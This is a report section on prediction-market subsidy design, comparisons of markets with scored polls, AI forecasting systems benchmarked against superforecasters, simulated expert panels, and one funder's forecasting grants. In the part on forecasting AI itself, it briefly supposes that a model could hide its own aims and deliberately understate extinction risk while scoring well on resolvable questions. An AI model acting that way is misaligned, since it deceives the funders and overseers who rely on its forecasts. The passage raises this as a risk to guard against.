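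### How Hanson's rule works

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, starts from the logarithmic score, which rewards honest forecasts. Under his rule there is a single current forecast, and anyone can replace it with their own. When the question resolves, each person receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. Someone who changes the probability from r to p therefore gains

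b ln(p/r) if the event happens, and b ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)] if it doesn't.

Traders can expect to make money if they improve the forecast and to lose money if they make it worse. The sponsor sets the size of the stakes by choosing the liquidity parameter, b.

Traders don't need to know any of this, because they just buy and sell shares. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. When traders hold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the cost function is

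C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A trader pays the amount their purchase adds to C, and the current price of a "yes" share is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) shows that trading at these prices is equivalent to replacing the forecast.

Suppose b is $10,000 and the market opens with no shares sold, so the price is 50%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 60% buys about 4,055 "yes" shares for $2,231, which moves the price to 60%. If the event happens, the shares pay $4,055 and the trader makes a profit of $1,823. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $2,231. If the true chance is 60%, the expected profit is about $201 (own calculations).

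The sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts, because the scores in between cancel out. If a market opens at 50%, the sponsor loses the most when traders become certain of the right answer. That loss is b ln 2, or about $6,930, however many people trade. Most questions cost less. If the market closes at 80% and that is the true chance, the expected loss is about $1,930. *LOPMM* (2026) shows that the expected loss is generally b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the closing and opening prices, the same quantity that the adversarial collaboration used to measure cruxes.

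*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points out that the rule doesn't need many traders, because it works as a simple scoring rule when trading is thin and as a market maker when trading is busy. IARPA, which funds intelligence research, paid for two markets that Hanson worked on. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that the first, DAGGRE, ran from September 2011 to May 2013 with about 300 users a month and about 100 questions on foreign affairs open at a time. It paid users $3,000 a month, apparently in total, and none of it for accuracy. Its successor, SciCast, was planned to have 3,000 unpaid users forecast 1,000 questions on science and technology.

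### Thirty-one dollars for halving a risk

The subsidy pays well for moving a price away from 50%, but poorly for the corrections that matter most when the risk is small. Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe trades at 2% and a well-informed trader correctly thinks the chance is 1%. With b at $10,000, the trader expects to earn

$10,000 × [0.01 ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.98)] ≈ $31.

That would pay for about eight minutes of work at the hourly rate LEAP pays its median expert. The trader also has to put up $6,931 and loses all of it if the catastrophe happens. The table shows the expected profit from correctly halving a price, and that profit as a share of the $6,931 at risk (own calculations).

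| Correction | Expected profit | Share of the money at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | $367 | 5.3% |
| 10% to 5% | $167 | 2.4% |
| 2% to 1% | $31 | 0.45% |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | $3 | 0.04% |

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Traders in a subsidised market would expect to earn very little for settling this 35-fold disagreement. A superforecaster would expect about $30 for moving the price from 0.35% to 0.01% if the superforecasters were right, and an expert would expect about $90 for moving it from 0.01% to 0.35% if the experts were right (own calculations).

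A larger subsidy would raise the trader's expected profit, but that profit would still be only 0.45% of the money at risk. To raise the profit from $31 to $5,000, the sponsor would need a b of about $1.6 million and the trader would have to risk $1.1 million. Few people who know a lot about AI risk have that much to spare, and those who do can find better investments.

If the market opens at 50%, the first trader to push the price down to 1% can expect to earn about $6,370 for telling the sponsor that a catastrophe is unlikely. To avoid paying for this, Hanson advises opening the market at the sponsor's own best estimate. With an opening price of 2%, the expected cost is at most $980 if the sponsor's estimate is right. But the b ln 2 limit no longer applies, and the sponsor could owe up to $39,120 if the event happens and traders predicted it (own calculations).

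A funder can also change the market maker's pricing formula. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) compares Hanson's rule with one based on logarithmic utility. For the same maximum loss, the logarithmic-utility rule moves the price less per share traded when prices are near 0 or 1, so traders can earn more by correcting prices there. They earn less near 50%, and the paper proves that no rule of this kind can do better than another at every price. A funder interested only in rare events might accept that trade-off, but a trader who buys "no" at 98 cents still can't make more than 2 cents a share.

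### Money that traders can't get back for years

These returns are worse on questions that take years to resolve. Someone who buys "no" at 97 cents gains 3 cents if they are right, a return of 3.1%. That is less than 0.8% a year over four years, and about 0.3% a year over ten.

If traders can earn 4% a year in a savings account, a "no" share that is certain to pay $1 in four years is worth only about 85 cents today. The "yes" price of an impossible event could therefore stay as high as 15% because traders would have no reason to bet against it. For a contract that resolves in ten years, the "yes" price could stay as high as 32% (own calculations). A price of 5% on a distant AI catastrophe could mean that traders see a 5% risk, or that nobody wants to tie up money betting that the risk is close to zero.

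Even on shorter contracts, small probabilities are hard to infer from prices. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered contracts on several valuation ranges, with a deadline at the end of 2027. For a valuation below $1.25 trillion, "yes" cost 2.4 cents and "no" cost 99.4 cents. Someone who thought the chance was between 0.6% and 2.4% could not expect to profit from buying either, so the prices narrow the probability only to within a factor of four.

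### Bets on extinction

Nobody can collect a payout after human extinction, so even a trader who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone has reason to buy "no" at 99 cents. They gain a cent if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, they would have had no use for the money anyway.

Some people would survive a smaller catastrophe and could collect their winnings, but the price can still be distorted. Suppose the true risk is 4%, and in half of those cases the trader dies or the exchange stops paying. The contract should then trade at about 2%, because that is the chance of a usable payout (own example). Correcting for this would require a separate forecast of how often the exchange would survive, which no market can supply.

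### Interest, proxies and conditional contracts

An exchange can pay interest on the money that traders have committed, which removes most of the penalty for waiting. Somebody has to fund the interest, although the exchange may be able to do so by investing deposits. Traders will also compare the interest with what they could earn elsewhere. If the exchange pays 4% a year and traders expect 7% from shares, a contract on an impossible event ten years away can still trade at about 25% (own calculation). Paying interest does not improve the pricing of contracts on extinction.

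Sponsors can also replace the distant question with a nearer one, such as whether evaluators will find a dangerous ability in an AI model by next year. Traders then get their money back soon and will still be alive to use it. But the market price is a forecast only for the nearer question, and the adversarial collaboration found that answering even its best near-term questions would remove only a small part of the uncertainty about catastrophe.

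Conditional contracts seem closer to what a funder needs. For example, traders could bet on AI damage if a government restricts new models, and everyone would get their money back if the restriction didn't happen. Hanson shows that, under his rule, a bet on A given B doesn't change the probability of B. Adding combinations of questions doesn't increase the maximum subsidy. A market covering all 1,024 combined outcomes of ten yes-or-no questions can lose at most $69,300, the same as ten separate markets (own calculation). However, Chen and colleagues prove that computing exact prices is intractable in general for several kinds of combined bet, though approximations exist.

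Refunding trades when a condition isn't met also weakens the incentive to correct prices. A trader who would expect to make $201 by correcting an ordinary contract expects only about $10 if the condition has a 5% chance of being met. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), Metaculus tried conditional questions, but the people meant to use the answers didn't use them.

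The prices can also mislead a funder about what a policy does. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is about to become dangerous. If it is, a disaster has a 20% chance without restrictions and a 10% chance with them. If it isn't, the chances are 2% and 1%. The restrictions halve the risk either way. But suppose the government imposes them in 80% of the dangerous cases and only 20% of the safe ones. Accurate conditional prices would then be 8.2% with restrictions and 5.6% without, which would make the restrictions look harmful (own example). A sponsor could avoid this by deciding at random whether to adopt a policy, but no government is likely to do that with AI regulation. A funder can instead survey experts directly about what the policy would cause.

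### What people trade on today

Trading on prediction markets has grown rapidly, but very little of it is on questions about AI. Dune's *Prediction Markets* puts monthly trading on the main platforms at less than $100 million at the start of 2024 and over $13 billion in November 2025. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports $19.46 billion in a single week in September 2026, with 80.5% of it on Kalshi.

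The most popular recurring question is which AI model is best. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists about $202 million of trading on Polymarket's monthly markets on this question from August 2025 to October 2026, and about $12 million on Kalshi's (own totals). Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and fell to about $4 million by autumn 2026.

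| Question | Exchange | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best AI model at the end of October 2026? | Polymarket | $4.2 million |
| Which named AI model is top at the end of October 2026? | Kalshi | $97,000 |
| Will there be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025? | Kalshi | $7.5 million by March 2026 |
| Will there be an AI industry downturn by the end of 2026? | Polymarket | $1.8 million by March 2026 |
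| Will OpenAI announce that it has achieved AGI before 2027? | Polymarket | $78,000 by June 2026 |

The figures for layoffs and the downturn come from PredictMarketCap, and the one for AGI comes from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). Traders have put far more money into the monthly ranking than into a question closer to what a safety funder wants to know. An Asterisk article argues that the "best model" markets are too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. Its author now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, but the criticism is easy to check. The markets resolve by users' votes on the Arena website, not by tests of what models can do.

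Volume is a poor guide to how much information a price contains. About $7.5 million of the $29 million traded on the January 2026 question was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company whose contract stood at 0% when it resolved, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*. Trackers also measure volume differently. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November* shows $2.7 million for a contract on the French company Mistral, while Struct's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of November* shows $293,000 from 685 traders. This may be because some trackers count every share at its $1 face value, even if the buyer paid a fraction of a cent.

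Polymarket and Kalshi mostly match traders with each other, so no sponsor has to take the other side. Apart from any rewards the exchanges pay to keep trading going, informed traders profit from people who bet badly. That works for sports, where millions of people enjoy betting. Few people would bet for fun on whether an AI lab will follow its safety policy, so an expert could win little unless a funder supplied the money.

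Contracts on AI catastrophe are easiest to find on Manifold, because anyone can write a question there, but traders bet only play money. No funder appears to have published results from subsidising a real-money market on AI catastrophe.

### Accuracy on AI questions is mostly unknown

Nobody seems to have published a separate accuracy score for AI questions on these three sites. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets now put the arrival of artificial general intelligence in the 2030s, but that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check such dates against.

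The best available evidence is an Asterisk article that isn't limited to AI questions. It covers 5,703 resolved Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that its author considered potentially useful, using their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before they settled. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter contracts showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since. The two exchanges shared too few questions with Manifold or Metaculus to allow a comparison.

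Markets with little trading can be badly wrong. Kalshi's weekly questions on COVID-19 averaged only $8,000 of trading each. One was whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021. It stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it resolved "yes". One such miss doesn't show that a market is badly calibrated, but prices in a thinly traded AI market could be just as slow to reflect a sudden change.

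### Manipulators, insiders and badly written rules

Low stakes also make it cheap to distort a price. In a market with a b of $10,000, someone who wants AI to look dangerous can push a contract from 2% to 10% and lose only $852 if the event doesn't happen. Another trader who knows that 2% is right can expect to earn $513 by pushing it back, but has to risk about $16,100 (own calculations). In experiments, manipulators have usually failed, because false prices attract traders who profit by correcting them. That is less reassuring when few people are watching and the correction takes so much capital. If journalists or officials start to quote a price, the publicity could easily be worth $852 to a manipulator.

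Insiders create a different problem. Asterisk reports that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. Such trades can make a price more accurate by revealing inside information. But if b is $10,000 and an employee who knows that a release is coming moves the price from 40% to 99%, they earn about $9,060 if the release happens (own calculation). This is more than the sponsor's maximum loss because part of it comes from whoever had pushed the price down to 40%. The sponsor will have spent nearly the whole subsidy to learn the news slightly early. Outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may also stop trading, which leaves fewer people to forecast things that no insider knows.

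Kalshi settles its markets using data sources named in advance, while Polymarket uses outside systems such as UMA, in which a proposed answer stands unless someone challenges it. Payouts can depend as much on a contract's rules as on the event. In October 2026 Polymarket paid people who had bet on Google to have the best model, while all three of Kalshi's contracts on named models settled "no" because none of them covered the winner. The two exchanges also check the ranking two hours apart. If two companies are still tied after Polymarket's other tests, it chooses the one that comes first alphabetically.

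Those rules are at least clear. ClearMarket gives the OpenAI contract a C for clarity, partly because it relies on more than one source and has no rule for conflicts between them. A contract on whether AI caused a disaster would be even harder to settle. After a power failure that kills hundreds of people, investigators might blame an AI system, the engineers who installed it or a hacker, and traders would win or lose money depending on the answer.

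### Markets against scored polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compares prediction markets with asking people for probabilities and scoring them, using data from IARPA's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. The experiment had more than 2,400 participants and covered 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. They ranked traders by earnings and the others by Brier score.

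Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result for calibration. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. The polls' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time. The analysis excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so they didn't cause this result.

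That experiment compared different people, but in the tournament's third year the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team, had the same people trade and give probabilities. It assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 questions and asked them for a probability each time they placed an order. The table shows Brier scores on the doubled scale, from 0 to 2.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
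| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of probabilities only | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| The same, with the average pushed towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |

The gap between 0.227 and 0.210 is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). It is about the same as assigning the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. A sponsor who only averages the poll answers would do clearly better with a market, so most of the polls' success comes from the statistics applied afterwards. Averaging the market price with the adjusted poll beat the price alone (p = 0.004), even though the same people had supplied both, so people apparently know things that they don't express in their trades.

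The market did best just before a question resolved and when buyers' and sellers' prices were close together. Its score worsened relative to the poll's by 0.014 for each month left before resolution. Based on the researchers' estimates, the poll is ahead until about three months before resolution if there is no gap between buying and selling prices, and almost until the end if the gap is 20 points (own calculations). Ten of the 535 traders placed about a third of the orders.

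A later analysis was more favourable to Hanson's rule. The markets in the 2017 experiment had matched traders with each other, without a sponsor's money to take the other side. Hanson's *Elite-Only Financial Markets* summarises a comparison by Atanasov and others that covered 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from all four years of the tournament. Markets that used his rule beat those that matched traders with each other, mainly when there were few traders, and did about as well as the best polls. Selecting the most accurate 2% of forecasters and using only them in later years improved accuracy by 14–18%, whether they traded or answered polls.

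Hanson is not neutral about his own invention, but Mellers and Tetlock, two of the researchers behind the comparison, founded Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. Their agreement on the result is reassuring because their interests are opposed. For a funder, the result means that who takes part matters more than the choice between a well-designed market and a well-designed poll.

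### Do the results apply to AI?

The 113 questions in the second experiment were open for an average of 102 days and covered topics such as elections, treaties and military clashes. The traders competed for status, not money. Atanasov says that thousands of traders with serious money at stake might do better, but nobody has tested this.

The geopolitical results are probably a fair guide to AI questions that resolve within a few months. Such questions run for about as long and resolve about as clearly, and organisers can build up forecasters' records quickly. Atanasov's team needed about 20 resolved questions per person before it could give more weight to skilled forecasters. But AI developments tend to arrive together, so 20 AI questions may be a weaker test of skill than 20 questions about different countries.

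The results are a weaker guide to AI questions that resolve years from now. The polls' growing advantage over longer periods and the cost of tying up money in a market both suggest that a funder should prefer polls. But the experiments tested periods of months, so applying their results to 2050 is guesswork. The winning method also used a formula that pushed average forecasts towards 0 or 1. This improved scores on geopolitical questions, but it would turn a 2% risk of catastrophe into 0.04% (own calculation), so a funder who copied the method without checking this step could greatly underestimate the risk.

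### Where a subsidy is worth paying

Markets are most useful when the best estimate may change within a week. When the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the forecast chance of a US recession that year rose from about 25% to 35%. A monthly panel might not have been asked until weeks later, and a hired panel would have needed a new contract. Similar shocks happen in AI, such as a surprise model release or a government order to withdraw a model.

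Anyone can join a market, including people a funder's staff would never find. A little-known engineer who understands a new training method can profit from that knowledge without a publication record or an invitation. Hanson recommends keeping public markets open even though small elite groups are more accurate, because whoever certifies the elite might be pressured to favour insiders. But traders have good reason to keep quiet about what they know until they have finished buying, so the funder gets few rationales.

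If a question attracts bettors without a subsidy, a funder can read the market price for free, so funders should check for an existing contract before paying for a new one. If a subsidy is needed, a funder can lose at most $6,930 with a b of $10,000, well below the $20,000 to $25,000 per question that Good Judgment charged in two contracts. However, that figure excludes the platform, legal work and staff to write and settle the question, and the Metaculus contest cost only about $900 per question in total.

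The subsidy works best on a question with a price near 50%, a result due within months and a source that both sides accept for settling it. Whether the US government will restrict another AI model in the next six months could be such a question, if the sponsor defines "restrict" carefully. A trader who corrects that price from 50% to 40% expects to make $201, with the money tied up only until summer. The same subsidy on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would attract almost nobody with useful information.

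## AI systems as a cheaper source of forecasts

Hiring a panel or subsidising a market makes little sense for a question that only one funder cares about, but AI forecasting systems will answer almost any question within minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes how Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, with reasons and 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

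This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. The question won't resolve for 14 years, and the two AI systems may rely on similar models and the same web pages.

### From question to probability

Companies build these systems around general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how one of the best, from Cassi AI, works:

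1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves up-to-date material.
3. It filters out anything irrelevant or old.
4. Several language models each make a forecast.
5. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Suppose a funder asks whether the US government will restrict another AI model within six months. The sub-questions might include which agencies have the power to do so and which companies plan to release models in that period. If the models in step 4 answer 12%, 15% and 40%, the model in step 5 might give the 40% forecast little weight because that forecast relies on an outdated news story (own example).

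Metaculus runs simpler bots as a baseline. Each searches the internet, gives the results to one language model with about 30 lines of instructions, collects five forecasts and combines them. The instructions tell the model to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice on most subjects, but it may cause the bots to underestimate AI progress.

AI systems' main advantage over human forecasters is the amount of research they can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. De Neufville also writes that the systems can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability and can be overconfident.

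Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots for *Programming Prescience* and found that they often added features that brought no benefit. Most of the builders tested their changes in an improvised way, so a funder can't assume that a more elaborate bot is more accurate.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. Software generates the "dataset" questions from published series such as share prices and economic statistics. The "market" questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus and more often require judgment about one-off events.

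In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came top and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to one side would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The figure was 14–16% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that these systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

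*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported parity on ForecastBench in November 2025. But that test used questions whose answers were already known, so searches could have found pages written after the event. For the July result, the systems made their forecasts before the questions resolved.

The human forecasts in this comparison are much older than the AI forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. Newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but doesn't seem to have published any results by early December.

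ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Its scoring index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for answering 50% every time. Copying the market price would score 70.9. In August 2026 the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did reliably better after he corrected for the number of entries tested.

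Market prices help AI systems forecast, but good prices rarely exist for questions about AI risk. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it. Systems with search tools would presumably lose less without prices, but nobody has published the same comparison for them.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the July comparison was unfair to people. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its points are sound. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas teams did better than individuals in earlier research. Some of the "market" questions also look like dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

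Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. This is a weaker objection to comparing AI systems with people, since Dominus found that the superforecasters also saw the prices and mentioned them in their rationales.

The company prefers a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. Rates were cut, but a forecast of 90% would have had a Brier score of only 0.01 (own calculation). Superforecasters would need many such wins to show a useful advantage.

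### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Two of these objections don't apply to Metaculus's contests, which use new human forecasts each season and let the forecasters talk to each other. Metaculus chooses ten professionals based on their records on the site and gives them three days for each question. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' answers. The analysis compares the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that did best on other questions.

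For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 60% and the humans gave it 66%, the bots score −9.5. The table shows the average score for each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) is the source of the scores, and the last column contains our own calculations.

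| Season | Bots' average score | Typical shortfall in the probability bots gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The spring contest had 99 shared questions and a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4, so either side could have had a modest advantage. The best human forecasters still tended to beat the best individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

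In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin" in every contest, which was true of the results then available. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) appeared in September, and the summer results followed in December.

More bots don't necessarily produce a better forecast. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. A funder who buys forecasts from several AI systems should first check each one's track record and leave out the weak ones.

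The contests cover questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For such questions, a funder now has little reason to pay for a human panel solely to get a more accurate probability.

### Simulated expert panels

Language models can also play domain experts, who are scarce and slow to recruit. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a model different professional roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The panel then followed the Delphi method, with another copy summarising the answers between rounds.

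The study's most prominent result is a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 between the panels' estimates and AI agents' actual scores on three hacking tests. This correlation does not measure agreement with human experts or with the damage real attackers caused. Each panel estimated one agent's hidden score from the other agents' scores and descriptions. A panel told that a stronger model solved 60% of the tasks and a weaker one 22.5% can do well by choosing a number in between. The result shows that language models can estimate each other's abilities fairly well, but a forecast of cybercrime also depends on what criminals do with those abilities.

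The comparison with human panels is less favorable. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware study by Murray and colleagues, in which two small groups of experts had disagreed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of the group that saw more risk, so it was at least 11.6 points from the other group (own calculation). Claude Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from the group that saw more risk, and its estimates were mostly higher. Because the two expert groups disagreed, a match with one of them can't show that an AI panel is right.

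The differences are larger for quantities with no upper limit. The researchers also repeated the ransomware study, whose baseline was ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each. The table shows the median estimates for the most capable AI in that study, and the last column contains this report's own calculations.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts by each | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
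| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | about 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

A funder who used Claude's forecasts would plan for about 19 times as many attacks as one who used GPT-5.1's, before considering how many succeed. Lorenz and Fritz found that the models' written reasons didn't explain the gap, because both listed much the same limits on crime, such as law enforcement.

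One model playing five roles is not equivalent to five independent experts. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model were 2.4 points apart on average, while estimates from the same role on different models were 4.8 points apart. After discussion, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. Close agreement within a panel is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. Running a second company's model is a better check than adding more roles.

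Discussion also made one mistake worse. An ambiguous worksheet led four of Claude's five panellists to start from an average ransom of $165,000, which included victims who paid nothing, instead of the intended $550,000. The fifth read it correctly and estimated $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after learning that the others were lower. The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning, clarified the wording and reran the panel, and all the panellists then started close to $550,000. Rerunning a human panel would have meant asking nine experts to come back.

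### More than 100 times cheaper?

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has written that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. The prices already support the claim about cost (own calculations).

| AI forecast | Human comparison | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, $8 per question | GiveWell's superforecaster panel, $24,000 per question | 3,000 |
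| FutureSearch, $8 per question | Metaculus AI contest, about $900 per question | about 110 |
| GPT-5.1 ransomware panel, $0.22 per estimate | Nine human experts, about $720 per estimate | about 3,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 ransomware panel, $1.51 per estimate | Nine human experts, about $720 per estimate | about 480 |

The two AI panels cost $10.94 and $75.59 in total, and each produced 50 estimates in about 11 minutes. The $720 covers only the experts' estimated fees.

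These ratios leave out the funder's own work. If an employee spends two hours at $100 an hour writing the question and checking the sources, the $8 forecast costs $208. That is still about 115 times cheaper than GiveWell's panel, but only about four times cheaper than the Metaculus contest. The AI panels also needed a human study for their evidence and as a standard for comparison.

Low prices make some new kinds of study practical. A funder could ask how ten yes-or-no developments would jointly affect the chance of an AI disaster, which would take 1,024 forecasts, one for each combination of outcomes. No human panel would answer that many questions, but an AI system could do so at $8 per forecast, or about $8,200 in total.

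It is less clear how accurate the answers would be. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and still rate the best superforecasters above AI systems. They are also using a computer strategy game to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. They can reload a saved game, change one choice and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real AI policy.

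### Forecasting AI itself

AI systems, like most people, have underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI solved one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of about 0.90. An AI system that learns from past forecasting questions may come to expect too little change, because most of those questions are about slower-moving subjects.

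AI systems have no accuracy score for forecasts of AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament found no clear link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk, and nobody has shown that the link is stronger for machines. Alexander gave little weight to AI forecasts on a longer-term question. When he asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres, FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, who has allies working for such a treaty, remained hopeful, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. He admitted that this looked bad, but his reasoning is fair and applies equally to low estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

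AI forecasts of AI risk have a further problem, because the companies that train the models have a commercial interest in the answer. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI systems could end up with the opinions of their makers or of governments, and suggests relying on whichever methods forecast best. A biased system would score worse on questions such as elections, but this test can't work for extinction, because nobody can score that forecast. A model could be accurate on every question that resolves and still understate the risk of extinction, perhaps because its developer trained it to sound reassuring, or because it has aims of its own and reason to hide them.

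Human experts also have interests that can bias their forecasts, but a panel can include people whose interests conflict. The closest equivalent for AI is to use models from competing developers. This helps if the models have different biases, but not if they have all learned to understate the risk.

Funders may miss such bias if they read only the models' explanations. In the ransomware study, the explanations from Claude's panellists never mentioned the $165,000 starting point behind their low estimates, which the researchers found only in the longer record of the model's reasoning. A funder who buys an AI estimate of catastrophic risk should therefore ask for that record and pay a human specialist to read it, which will probably cost far more than the forecast.

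## One funder's forecasting programme and the dispute over its value

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave money to the adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's argument and LEAP. By late 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million. Most of the money supported organisations, not single studies, so the programme's spending includes costs that a price per question leaves out. In 2026 the programme became the main example in an argument about whether forecasting deserves charitable money.

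### From a one-off grant to a focus area

In March 2016 the foundation gave Tetlock $500,000 for his work at the University of Pennsylvania. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* describes the grant as speculative and one-off. Tetlock had two projects in mind. In one, experts on opposite sides of a polarised issue, such as US health insurance reform, would write and answer forecasting questions about it. In the other, his team would turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers.

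The foundation hoped that people would one day routinely compare policy claims with the best available forecasts, though it thought this grant alone was very unlikely to achieve this. It would consider the project a moderate success if it had the kind of influence that Nate Silver's statistical models have had on the analysis of US presidential elections. The foundation also recorded a forecast that the project had a 50% chance of converting at least five more pundits' predictions by the end of 2016. This forecast was easy to check, but it measured the project's output rather than any improvement in public debate.

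Later grants were much larger. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* records a $5.5 million grant to Metaculus in May 2022, and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* records another $3 million a year later. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $6.3 million over three years in December 2022, partly to build a new forecasting platform.

Forecasting became a separate focus area in early 2024, with two full-time staff. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) wrote that the team wanted more use of forecasting by decision-makers and accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence their choices. He was still unsure which kinds of project were most promising. By then the foundation had committed about $14.8 million to Metaculus and the institute (own calculation). Several readers doubted that forecasting was a good cause for a charity, and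 Tereick added a link to his reply at the top of the announcement.

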